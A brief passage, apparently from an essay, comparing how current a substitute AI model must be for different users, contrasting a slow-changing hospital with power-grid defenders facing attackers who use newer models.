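How good the substitute has to be depends on the work. A hospital that needs years to change its procedures could probably manage with an open-weight model that is six months behind. A team defending a power grid might not, if the attackers have a newer model that finds flaws the older one misses.
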